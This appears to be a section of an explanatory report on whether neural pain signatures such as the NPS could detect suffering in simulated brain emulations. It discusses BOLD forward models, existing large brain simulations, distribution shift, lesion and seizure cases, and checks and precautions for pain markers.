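According to the first two equations, active neurons release a chemical signal, possibly nitric oxide, that speeds up blood flow. The signal fades by itself, and the extra flow suppresses it further. In the third equation, the veins swell while inflow exceeds outflow. The fourth describes the amount of deoxyhaemoglobin in the veins, which enters as tissue takes oxygen from the blood and leaves with the outflow. When blood flows faster, tissue extracts a smaller share of the oxygen, so the amount of deoxyhaemoglobin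 falls. The last equation calculates the BOLD signal, which rises as a result.

The next table follows a burst so short that its only immediate effect is to raise s from 0 to 0.5.

| Seconds after the burst | s | Flow (f) | Volume (v) | Deoxyhaemoglobin (q) | BOLD change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.8% |
| 4 | −0.13 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.7% |
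| 7 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.0% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | −0.1% |

Blood flow peaks after about two seconds, at 45% above its resting level. The faster flow flushes out deoxyhaemoglobin, which is lowest after just over four seconds, when the BOLD signal is near its peak. Flow then drops slightly below normal for several seconds. Deoxyhaemoglobin builds up again, and the BOLD signal briefly falls below its starting level.

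This conversion removes much of the detail in the simulated activity. Ten tiny bursts within half a second would produce almost the same curve as one larger burst. The later equations are also nonlinear, so a burst twice as strong would not produce exactly twice the BOLD signal.

### Simulated brains that have produced BOLD signals

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, the best-known large model with a synthetic BOLD signal, from Fudan University in Shanghai. The model has up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion connections, and simulating one second of brain time takes 65 to 119 seconds on 14,012 graphics processors. The team based the model on MRI scans of one author and used the Balloon-Windkessel equations to convert its firing rates into a BOLD signal for every voxel.

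When the volunteer was resting, simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The team had adjusted the strength of the model's synapses to follow the same recording, so the model wasn't predicting anything new.

In a harder test, the volunteer looked at 30 pictures for three seconds each and rated how pleasant they felt from 0 to 10. The model has no simulated eyes, so the team took the real BOLD signal from the volunteer's primary visual cortex, estimated the input currents that would reproduce it, and fed them into the same part of the model. The rest of the simulated brain kept its resting-state settings. The correlation with the real signals was 0.98 in the visual cortex, where the input had been fitted to the signal, but averaged 0.53 across the brain. It was only 0.37 in subcortical regions and 0.35 in the brainstem, which is discouraging for pain research because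 signals of tissue damage pass through these areas.

The team then trained a linear model to predict the ratings from the volunteer's real scans and applied it to the simulated BOLD maps, which is close to scoring an emulation with a brain signature. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575, so a decoder trained on scans of a living brain can work on simulated scans of a model of that brain. But the simulation's input came from the volunteer's own brain activity while they looked at the same pictures. If activity in the visual cortex already contained information about how pleasant a picture was, the simulation could have produced this correlation just by passing that information on. The result also comes from only one person and 30 pictures.

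A pain experiment with this method would have the same weakness. Suppose researchers scanned someone during a burn, copied the activity of the somatosensory cortex into a model, and got a high NPS score. The score would partly reflect the real scan. In a fairer test, the model would receive only the skin temperature and generate the response itself.

In *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, the same group (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result for sounds, using a model of the cortex and subcortex with 20 billion neurons. Predicted and real ratings correlated at 0.585. The match with the volunteer's scans improved as the team added neurons and connections. In a version with one billion neurons, it also improved, from an average correlation of 0.49 to 0.67, when they fitted the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and three other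 regions to the resting scan, rather than the thalamus alone. Fitting these regions helps to imitate a resting brain, but it would undermine a pain test, because the NPS has large weights in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and the model would be copying activity there from a scan.

Other groups have relied less on fitting. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, simulated a small column of tissue from each of 34 areas in one hemisphere, with a total of 3.47 million neurons. They used the total synaptic current in each area as a stand-in for the BOLD signal and examined which areas' currents rose and fell together. The resulting pattern correlated with that of resting volunteers at between 0.33 and 0.47, depending on how strong they made the long-distance connections. The volunteers' patterns correlated more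 strongly with one another, at 0.63 on average. The simulation included no task and no thalamus.

A much smaller kind of model can reproduce the direction in which a task changes the BOLD signal. In *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models into a Connectome-Based Model of the Cerebral Cortex*, the synthetic BOLD signal of ten simulated subjects was higher during a memory task than during passive viewing. But the model contained circuits designed for this task, so the result doesn't show that a copy of a brain's wiring would respond correctly to a stimulus its builders hadn't planned for.

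Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* that they had simulated 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. Both CerebroSim and the Digital Brain estimate the connections between voxels from MRI and then draw the individual synapses at random. They therefore don't reproduce anyone's actual wiring and aren't emulations in the 2025 report's sense. None of the experiments described here included a painful stimulus.

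### Choices that change the score

Two researchers could get different NPS scores from the same simulated spikes, because nobody knows exactly which neural events drive blood flow. Rosa, Kilner and Penny (2011) wrote in *Bayesian Comparison of Neurovascular Coupling Models Using EEG-fMRI* that there was no consensus on how much of the BOLD signal came from neurons firing and how much from synaptic input. Maith and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved in 2022.

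To test how much the method of calculating the BOLD signal matters, Maith and colleagues simulated a small network, increased its input fivefold for a tenth of a second, and calculated the signal in six ways. In three of them, a single measure of activity controlled the whole response. Firing rates produced a larger response than either measure of synaptic activity, but the three curves had nearly the same shape. In the other three, separate neural processes controlled blood flow and oxygen use. Oxygen use rose first, so the BOLD signal dipped before it increased. The team didn't compare the results with real scans, so we can't tell from this experiment which version is right.

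Modellers must also choose how quickly the BOLD signal responds to neural activity. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (2026) describes simulations in which identical neural activity produced BOLD signals that peaked after about 2, 6 or 10 seconds, depending on the settings. As with newborns' scans, assuming the usual adult timing could lead to underestimating the slowest of these responses.

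The right settings may differ from region to region. *CausalMamba* (2025) describes a forward model that gives each of four regions its own delay, between 4 and 9.5 seconds. *Learned Hemodynamic Coupling Inference in Resting-State Functional MRI* (2026) varies κ and γ across the cortex because earlier work had found that these two constants strongly affect the response. This matters for the NPS because its score depends on the relative strength of activity in different places. If a modeller made the blood vessels of the insula too responsive, the score could rise without any change in neural firing.

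The overall size of the signal is also partly arbitrary. The forward model in *CausalMamba* scales each signal to a randomly chosen peak between 0.8% and 2.5%, and the choice of peak would change the NPS score. If a modeller halved both signals in the earlier four-voxel example, the burn would score 1.00 and the loud bang 0.73, both below the cutoff of 1.40. Wager's team had to re-estimate the cutoff even between real scanners.

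Cosine similarity solves the problem of overall scale because it depends only on the shape of the pattern. But it can't correct for one region's signal being too strong relative to another's, and it ignores the strength of the response, which may contain information about how much a stimulus hurts. Researchers would also need a new cutoff, which they could derive only from living people.

A partial brain's score is also unreliable, because missing regions can make it too low or too high. If an emulation lacked voxel 1 in the same example, the burn's score would fall from 2.00 to 1.00 and the test would miss it. Leaving out voxel 4, which has a negative weight, would raise the score to 2.10. Retraining the signature on human scans without the missing regions would be better than filling the gap with zeros, but it wouldn't correct for any influence those regions would have had on activity in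 the rest of the brain.

### Finding a calm baseline

An NPS score measures a change, so researchers also need a period in which the emulation isn't in pain. Maith and colleagues recommend a resting baseline for any model whose neurons are active at rest, because the Balloon equations assume z is zero at rest. Without this baseline, their simulated BOLD signal was above zero even at rest, and the response to the stimulus looked much weaker.

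Subtracting a baseline can hide constant pain, just as it can hide despair in a human scan. Suppose a group of simulated neurons fires 10 times a second when the emulation is comfortable and 20 when it is in pain. If a fault keeps the emulation in pain from the start, researchers would record 20 as the resting level and calculate a change of zero.

One advantage of an emulation over a patient is that programmers could save its complete state, run it once with a simulated burn and once without, and compare the two runs. They could repeat this with different random noise until the average difference was very precise, whereas a volunteer would have to endure dozens of burns. This would isolate the effect of the burn but wouldn't show whether the saved state was already painful. If the emulation can suffer, every repetition might also hurt it.

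### Mice, fish and flies

The alignment step depends on human brains having much the same layout. A mouse brain has a thalamus, an insula and a cingulate cortex, but nobody knows which cubic millimetre of a mouse's insula corresponds to a particular voxel in a person's. Researchers could give each mouse region the average weight of its human counterpart, but this would discard the fine pattern within regions that helped the NPS distinguish pain from rejection. The result would roughly measure overall activity in the pain matrix, which was similar in people who couldn't feel pain and in people who could.

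A larval zebrafish has no layered cortex, so many of the voxels with large weights have no obvious counterpart in its brain. A fly's brain is even less like a human's, with no thalamus or insula, and it gets oxygen through air-filled tubes instead of blood vessels. Someone could run a simulated fly's neural activity through the Balloon equations, but the output would describe a signal that no real fly produces.

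A signature trained on scans of mice would not need to be aligned with a human brain. But mice can't rate their pain, so the researchers would have to train it on the stimulus or on the animals' behaviour.

### Three routes to a marker

Researchers could obtain a marker for an emulation without simulating a scanner. They could train a new classifier on the simulated neurons, or train one on recordings from the living animal and apply it to the corresponding neurons in the emulation.

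| Approach | What tells the classifier which training cases are painful | What must also be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the scanner and use an existing signature | Ratings from human volunteers | The forward model and the alignment with a human brain |
| Train on simulated neurons | Nothing independent of the emulation | The assumption that a stimulus or reaction indicates felt pain |
| Train on recordings from the source animal | The living animal's behaviour, or a person's ratings | The match between recorded and simulated cells |

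The main advantage of simulating the scanner is that volunteers' ratings support the original signature. To check whether the method works for an emulation, researchers would ideally scan someone during a series of burns and later emulate that person's brain. They could then apply the same burns to the emulation and compare the real and synthetic maps. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because two errors can cancel out. If the simulated insula fired half as strongly as the real one but the modeller had made its blood vessels twice as responsive, the synthetic map would still roughly match the real one.

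Training a classifier on simulated neurons avoids the scanner and its blurring. Programmers could touch a simulated mouse's paw with a hot or a warm object 10,000 times, record every neuron, and train a classifier that separates the two with 99% accuracy. But they would know only that the classifier distinguishes hot from warm. To train a classifier for pain, they would need to label each recording by whether the simulated mouse was in pain, which is what they are trying to find out.

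Each substitute for those labels measures something else. If researchers label every burn as painful, the classifier may learn to detect nociception. If they use the mouse's reactions, it may learn to detect the commands that move a paw. They could label the runs with NPS scores from a synthetic scan, but the new classifier would reproduce the NPS's mistakes. A human emulation might be able to rate its own pain, but an accurate one would do so whether or not it felt anything.

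Simulating a general anaesthetic could help show whether a classifier is detecting nociception rather than pain. The drug should abolish any pain while leaving the nerve fibres in the skin active, so if the score for a burn stayed just as high, the classifier would probably be detecting nociception. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because anaesthetics also suppress a lot of brain activity that pain doesn't depend on.

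Recordings from the source animal provide somewhat better labels. Researchers could record a living mouse's amygdala during pinpricks and equally startling painless events, as Corder's team did, and train a classifier on the recordings. After the mouse died, they would find the same neurons in images of its sliced brain and apply the classifier to the simulated versions. The labels would still come from the stimulus and the mouse's behaviour, but a living mouse's capacity to feel pain is much less controversial than an emulation's.

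The score would then depend on how many neurons the researchers had matched correctly. Suppose the classifier adds up the spikes of 100 neurons, each of which fires 10 times during a pinprick, while their neighbours fire only twice. With perfect matching, the total is 1,000. If the researchers pick a neighbour instead of the right neuron in 40 cases, the total falls to 680. That lower total alone wouldn't show whether the emulation was in less pain or the matching was poor. Neurons also change their responses over time, so some that responded during the recording might have stopped doing so by the time the animal died.

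Almost no data exist for such a test. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine brain structure and activity from the same individual "exceptionally rare". The method would also need its own small forward model to predict a protein's glow from simulated spikes, because Corder's team measured that glow rather than spikes.

Experiments in mice could also improve the simulated scanner. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes simultaneous recordings of the BOLD signal and neural activity in mouse cortex, with the neural activity measured by a fluorescent calcium indicator. Similar recordings during painful and painless stimuli would let modellers estimate how activity becomes a BOLD signal in that animal instead of using constants from other studies. Modellers might also learn the conversion from data. In *A generative framework for unified representations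 bridging electrophysiological and haemodynamic brain activity* (2026), generated BOLD maps overlapped with real ones in four visual conditions, but a conversion learned from people looking at images might fail for a brain in pain.

Researchers can currently record thousands of individual neurons in mice, but mice can't rate their pain. People with implanted electrodes can rate each episode of pain, but their electrodes cover only a small part of the brain and usually combine the activity of many neurons, so researchers couldn't match most of the signal to particular simulated cells.

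## When a simulated brain behaves unlike a biological one

Researchers know how accurate a pain signature is only for brains and scans like those they tested it on. On other data, its accuracy can change without warning, a problem that machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Suppose a model based on adults predicts people's weight in kilograms by subtracting 100 from their height in centimetres. It predicts a reasonable 70 kg for someone 170 cm tall, but −10 kg for a toddler 90 cm tall. That mistake is easy to notice because weight can't be negative. No pain score is obviously impossible, so an equally bad prediction about a simulated brain could look normal.

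Errors in converting simulated spikes to a BOLD signal are one source of distribution shift. Another is that the simulated neurons may behave unlike living ones, which even a perfect conversion wouldn't correct. Schons (2025) writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that no existing brain model should count as fully accurate.

### What current models leave out

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested their simulated fly brain, which Eon Systems later connected to a virtual body, against real flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes the model, which simulates more than 127,000 identical, simple neurons using a real fly's wiring diagram. Of the 164 predictions they could check, 91% were correct. However, they don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate, and a pain score depends on how strong the activity is.

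Some of the model's wrong predictions arise because its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Phantom seems to be inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences a second cell type that normally inhibits the feeding pathway. In the model, this second type is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. A simulated mammal with the same flaw would lack any background inhibition that normally limits activity in its pain pathways.

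A simulated brain may also have the wrong synaptic strengths, because a wiring diagram shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong each synapse is. Modellers can adjust the strengths until the model reproduces recorded activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of an undisturbed brain often fit more than one set of strengths. Suppose a neuron receives input from cells A and B, which both fire 10 times a second throughout the recording. Strengths of 1 for A and 3 for B give a total input of 40, and so do strengths of 3 for A and 1 for B. Both models fit the recording, but a burn that doubles A's firing and leaves B's unchanged would raise the total to 50 in the first and 70 in the second, an increase three times as large.

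Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The fly model wrongly predicted that flies could start feeding on sugar without a cell type called Usnea. When Shiu's team disrupted a gene that these cells need to make neuropeptides (small signalling molecules), the flies behaved as if the cells were silent, so Usnea probably works at least partly through chemicals that the model doesn't include. Even the worm, with about 300 neurons, has more than 300 neuropeptides. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need about these chemicals, or about glia, the non-neuronal cells that support and regulate neurons. Schons had to leave glia and hormones out of the guide.

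According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers don't yet routinely connect brain models to a body and an environment. In OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate a worm, the simulated neurons controlled the body but received no signals back from it. A mammal's brain constantly receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Programmers who leave out these organs still have to choose a value for the missing input, even if it is zero.

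A model can also become unstable. Excitatory neurons activate one another, so if inhibition is too weak, activity can spread until large numbers of neurons fire together, much as in an epileptic seizure. The balance between excitation and inhibition is already a concern in fly models, including the one in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

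Finally, an emulation may run slower or faster than a living brain. The Digital Brain ran up to 119 times slower than real time. A slowdown shouldn't affect the score if every part slows equally, because each simulated second still contains the same events. Running faster than real time makes monitoring harder. If an emulation ran 1,000 times faster, a program that checked it once a second would miss almost 17 minutes of simulated time between checks.

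Each of these departures could make a pain score too high or too low. The table lists possible outcomes, since nobody has scored a simulated mammal.

| Departure | How the score could be high without suffering | How suffering could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified neurons | Without background inhibition, the insula responds strongly to a harmless touch | Neurons in the insula stay silent while other regions produce pain |
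| Guessed synaptic strengths | Connections into heavily weighted regions are too strong | The same connections are too weak, but pain arises through others |
| Missing neuromodulators, hormones or glia | The cortex responds to a burn but lacks the chemicals that keep a brain awake | Without natural opioids, the emulation is in constant pain, which disappears when researchers subtract the baseline |
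| Absent bodily input | The first signals from a new virtual body are startling but painless | A wrong value for carbon dioxide causes a feeling of suffocation, which a pain signature may miss |
| Runaway synchrony | Neurons in the insula fire together without causing pain | Activity is already at its maximum, so a burn can't raise it further |
| Altered speed | Neurons run faster than the simulated blood vessels, so responses to many harmless touches add up | A brief episode of pain falls between two checks |

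### Pain after widespread brain damage

Some living people's brains also differ greatly from the healthy pattern, and many of these people can say what they feel. The clearest reason to distrust a low score is a patient whom researchers call Roger. A viral infection at the age of 28 destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala on both sides.

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that Roger, at 55, put his hand in ice water on four separate days. He continuously rated either the intensity or the unpleasantness of the pain from 0 to 10. His rating reached 10 on three days and 8.7 on the fourth, but stayed near zero in warm water. On average, he pulled his hand out of the ice water after 87 seconds, while 29 healthy men kept theirs in for 185 seconds. This comparison is rough because the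 healthy men were much younger on average, but it is hard to doubt that Roger was in severe pain.

His NPS score is unknown because he moved too much in the scanner for the team to use the data. He would probably score lower than a healthy person in equal pain, because he has almost no tissue left in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, two of the regions where activity raises the score most.

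An emulation with a missing or silent insula could likewise be in pain despite a low score. But Roger's case doesn't show that removing these regions from an emulation would leave its pain intact. His brainstem, thalamus and most of his somatosensory cortex survived, and his brain had 27 years to reorganise. If programmers had just deleted an emulation's insula, the emulation would have had no time to adapt. It could never adapt if its connections were fixed, as they are in the fly model.

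### Seizures with and without pain

Conversely, epileptic seizures in the insula can involve intense activity in a pain region without any pain. Many begin with an aura, a feeling that the patient notices before other symptoms appear. Cleveland Clinic's *Decoding the Insula* (2026) reports on 45 patients in whom electrodes inside the brain confirmed that seizures started in the insula. Six had no aura, and their seizures all began in the front of the insula. Patients whose seizures began in the back most often felt a bodily sensation, particularly a painless tingling on one side. Painful auras occurred only when the seizure started in the upper part of the insula.

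Duong, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Topographical map of subjective states evoked by focal seizures and electrical stimulation*, found that electrically stimulating a part of the insula produced much the same feelings as a seizure there. In a larger study, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, stimulated 342 pairs of neighbouring electrodes in 50 people. About half of the pairs produced no feeling, 56 produced pain or heat, and 67 produced painless sensations such as tingling or pressure. At the front tip of the insula, 81 of 93 electrodes had no noticeable effect, although the current was about as strong as elsewhere. The same area became active when people had to notice rare events in a task, which fits its role in detecting salience.

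If runaway activity in an emulation's insula raised its pain score, the emulation would therefore not necessarily be in pain. Researchers still shouldn't dismiss the score as a malfunction, because some seizures hurt even though nothing has injured the body. None of these studies calculated NPS scores, so we don't know how often seizures would raise the score without causing pain. The patients who reported no aura might also have felt something and forgotten it.

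### Drugs that change blood flow

Some drugs change what a scanner measures with little or no change in neural activity. The review *Cholinergic modulation of cognition* describes two that affect acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that also acts on blood vessels. Scopolamine, which blocks some of acetylcholine's effects, reduced people's blood-flow response to touch stimulation but didn't change the brain's glucose uptake. Physostigmine, which strengthens acetylcholine's effects, raised blood flow across the brain without any apparent change in metabolism or electrical responses.

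Caffeine is harder to interpret because it affects both blood vessels and neurons. According to *Caffeine-Induced Global Reductions in Resting-State BOLD Connectivity Reflect Widespread Decreases*, it lowers resting blood flow and raises oxygen use, which together tend to enlarge the BOLD response to the same neural input. To separate the vascular effects from the neural ones, Diukova, Ware and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity during the scan (*Separating neural and vascular effects of caffeine using simultaneous EEG–FMRI*, 2012).

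In an emulation, the wrong settings for the simulated blood vessels could cause the same kind of error. Programmers could test how much a result depends on these settings by recalculating the score with many plausible values. A classifier that uses the simulated neurons directly would avoid this problem, but errors in the neurons themselves would still affect it.

### Checks on a marker

An emulation may be unable to report its pain, and researchers can't get new ratings from the original brain because they had to slice it up to map its wiring. But they can look for signs that a marker has stopped working.

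Researchers could check an emulation's score by comparing its activity with the scans used to develop the marker. Suppose activity in the volunteers' insula and thalamus always rose by the same amount, 1 unit in some scans and 3 in others. If activity rises by 3 in an emulation's insula and by 1 in its thalamus, each value is normal but the combination is new. A program could flag the result and withhold the score. The flag would mean the score is unreliable, not that the emulation is comfortable, since Roger's brain would probably trigger it too. A result without a flag would also be only limited evidence that the emulation is behaving like a biological brain, because very different patterns of spikes can produce the same BOLD map.

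Programmers could also test the marker with painless stimuli that are as salient as a burn, to check that it isn't just tracking salience. If the emulation can't rate salience, they could match the stimuli by how much each one interrupts what the simulated animal is doing. A marker that passed this test could still be detecting nociception rather than felt pain.

A simulated painkiller would provide different evidence. If simulated morphine lowered the response to a burn but not the response to a light touch, the marker would depend on something that opioids affect. But programmers have to decide what the simulated drug does to each receptor, so the result partly reflects their own assumptions. The drug could also fail for a trivial reason. If morphine normally works by quieting certain inhibitory neurons, it would have no effect in an emulation where those neurons never fire. The same flaw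 made Phantom ineffective in the fly model.

Silencing a circuit can reveal whether the emulation needs it for protective behaviour. Shiu and colleagues did something similar for feeding, silencing 200 simulated neurons one at a time. Of the cell types the team had studied earlier, real flies need five to start feeding on sugar, but only three of these five reduced the motor neuron's firing by more than 20% when silenced in the model. Silencing had the largest effect when the taste signal was weak, which suggests that other neurons can compensate when it is strong. So a supposed pain circuit may still contribute to milder pain even if silencing it has no effect during a severe burn.

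Researchers could also compare several markers. If two markers each give a false alarm in 20% of painless episodes and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of those episodes. But if both respond to salience, both could be wrong in up to 20%. The NPS and a classifier trained on NPS scores would therefore add little to each other. A better pair would be a signature based on volunteers' ratings and a marker based on recordings of individual neurons in mice.

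All of these checks compare the marker with something else researchers can observe, such as a stimulus, a drug's effect, an animal's behaviour or another marker. In volunteers, researchers could also compare the marker with what the person reported feeling. None of the checks can replace that report, because each would give the same result if the emulation processed tissue damage normally but felt nothing.

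### Does the original validation still count?

Someone who trusts the marker could argue that researchers don't need to validate it again for every new brain. If it worked in the living brain, and the emulation preserves the causes and effects of that brain's activity, the marker should mean much the same in both, provided that emulations can feel anything at all. Small errors in the simulation would then weaken the evidence without destroying it. The fly model provides some support for this view. Despite its crude neurons, it correctly predicted that activating a little-understood class of taste neurons would discourage flies from feeding. The model also depended on the fly's real wiring. When Shiu's team shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar-sensing neurons activated the feeding motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas they did so in every simulation with the correct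 strengths.

A sceptic could reply that a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the circuits that matter for pain. In one of Shiu's tests, the model predicted which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its mouthparts. It was right for 95% of them, but a model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 87%, because only 14 cell types had any effect. The fly model found 10 of those 14. Inhibitory cells and cells that release neuropeptides were especially likely to cause its errors, and both kinds affect pain in mammals.

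The sceptic's main point is that researchers can't know the marker's error rates in an emulation if they don't know how the emulation departs from a biological brain. Suppose they know only that the marker's sensitivity is between 30% and 90% and its specificity between 40% and 90%. With a prior probability of 10%, Bayes' rule gives a probability of pain between 5% and 50% after a high score, and between 1% and 16% after a low one. A high score could even make pain less likely, because at the bottom of both ranges the marker responds more often to painless events than to painful ones.

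Researchers can't yet say which omissions matter, so the sceptic has the better argument about any model they could build today. The case for trusting the marker would be stronger if an emulation correctly predicted how the living brain had responded to burns, painkillers and the silencing of particular neurons, when checked against recordings that the modellers had not used to tune it. Even then, the evidence would be strongest for conditions close to those tested.

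### Acting on high and low scores

A high score can justify caution even if it is weak evidence of suffering, because some precautions are very easy to take. Programmers who haven't concluded that the emulation is suffering could still pause it, save its state and look for a fault, such as runaway activity in the insula or a wrong carbon dioxide value. If they found nothing wrong, they could lower the simulated heat or repeat the experiment with a painkiller.

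A low score gives much less reassurance. Missing regions, weak connections or a baseline that was already painful could have lowered it, and a pain signature isn't designed to detect fear or despair. If researchers treated a low score as permission to continue and were wrong, they could repeat the mistake in thousands of copies.

Too many false alarms would cause serious problems, however. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 emulated mice that are never in pain and checks each one hourly, using a marker with a 5% false-alarm rate. It would get about 50 alarms an hour, or 1,200 a day. Staff might ignore them, or raise the cutoff so far that they also missed real pain. Giving simulated painkillers after every alarm would ruin many experiments. If the interruptions made emulated mice impractical, the laboratory might return to living mice, whose capacity to feel pain is much less in doubt.
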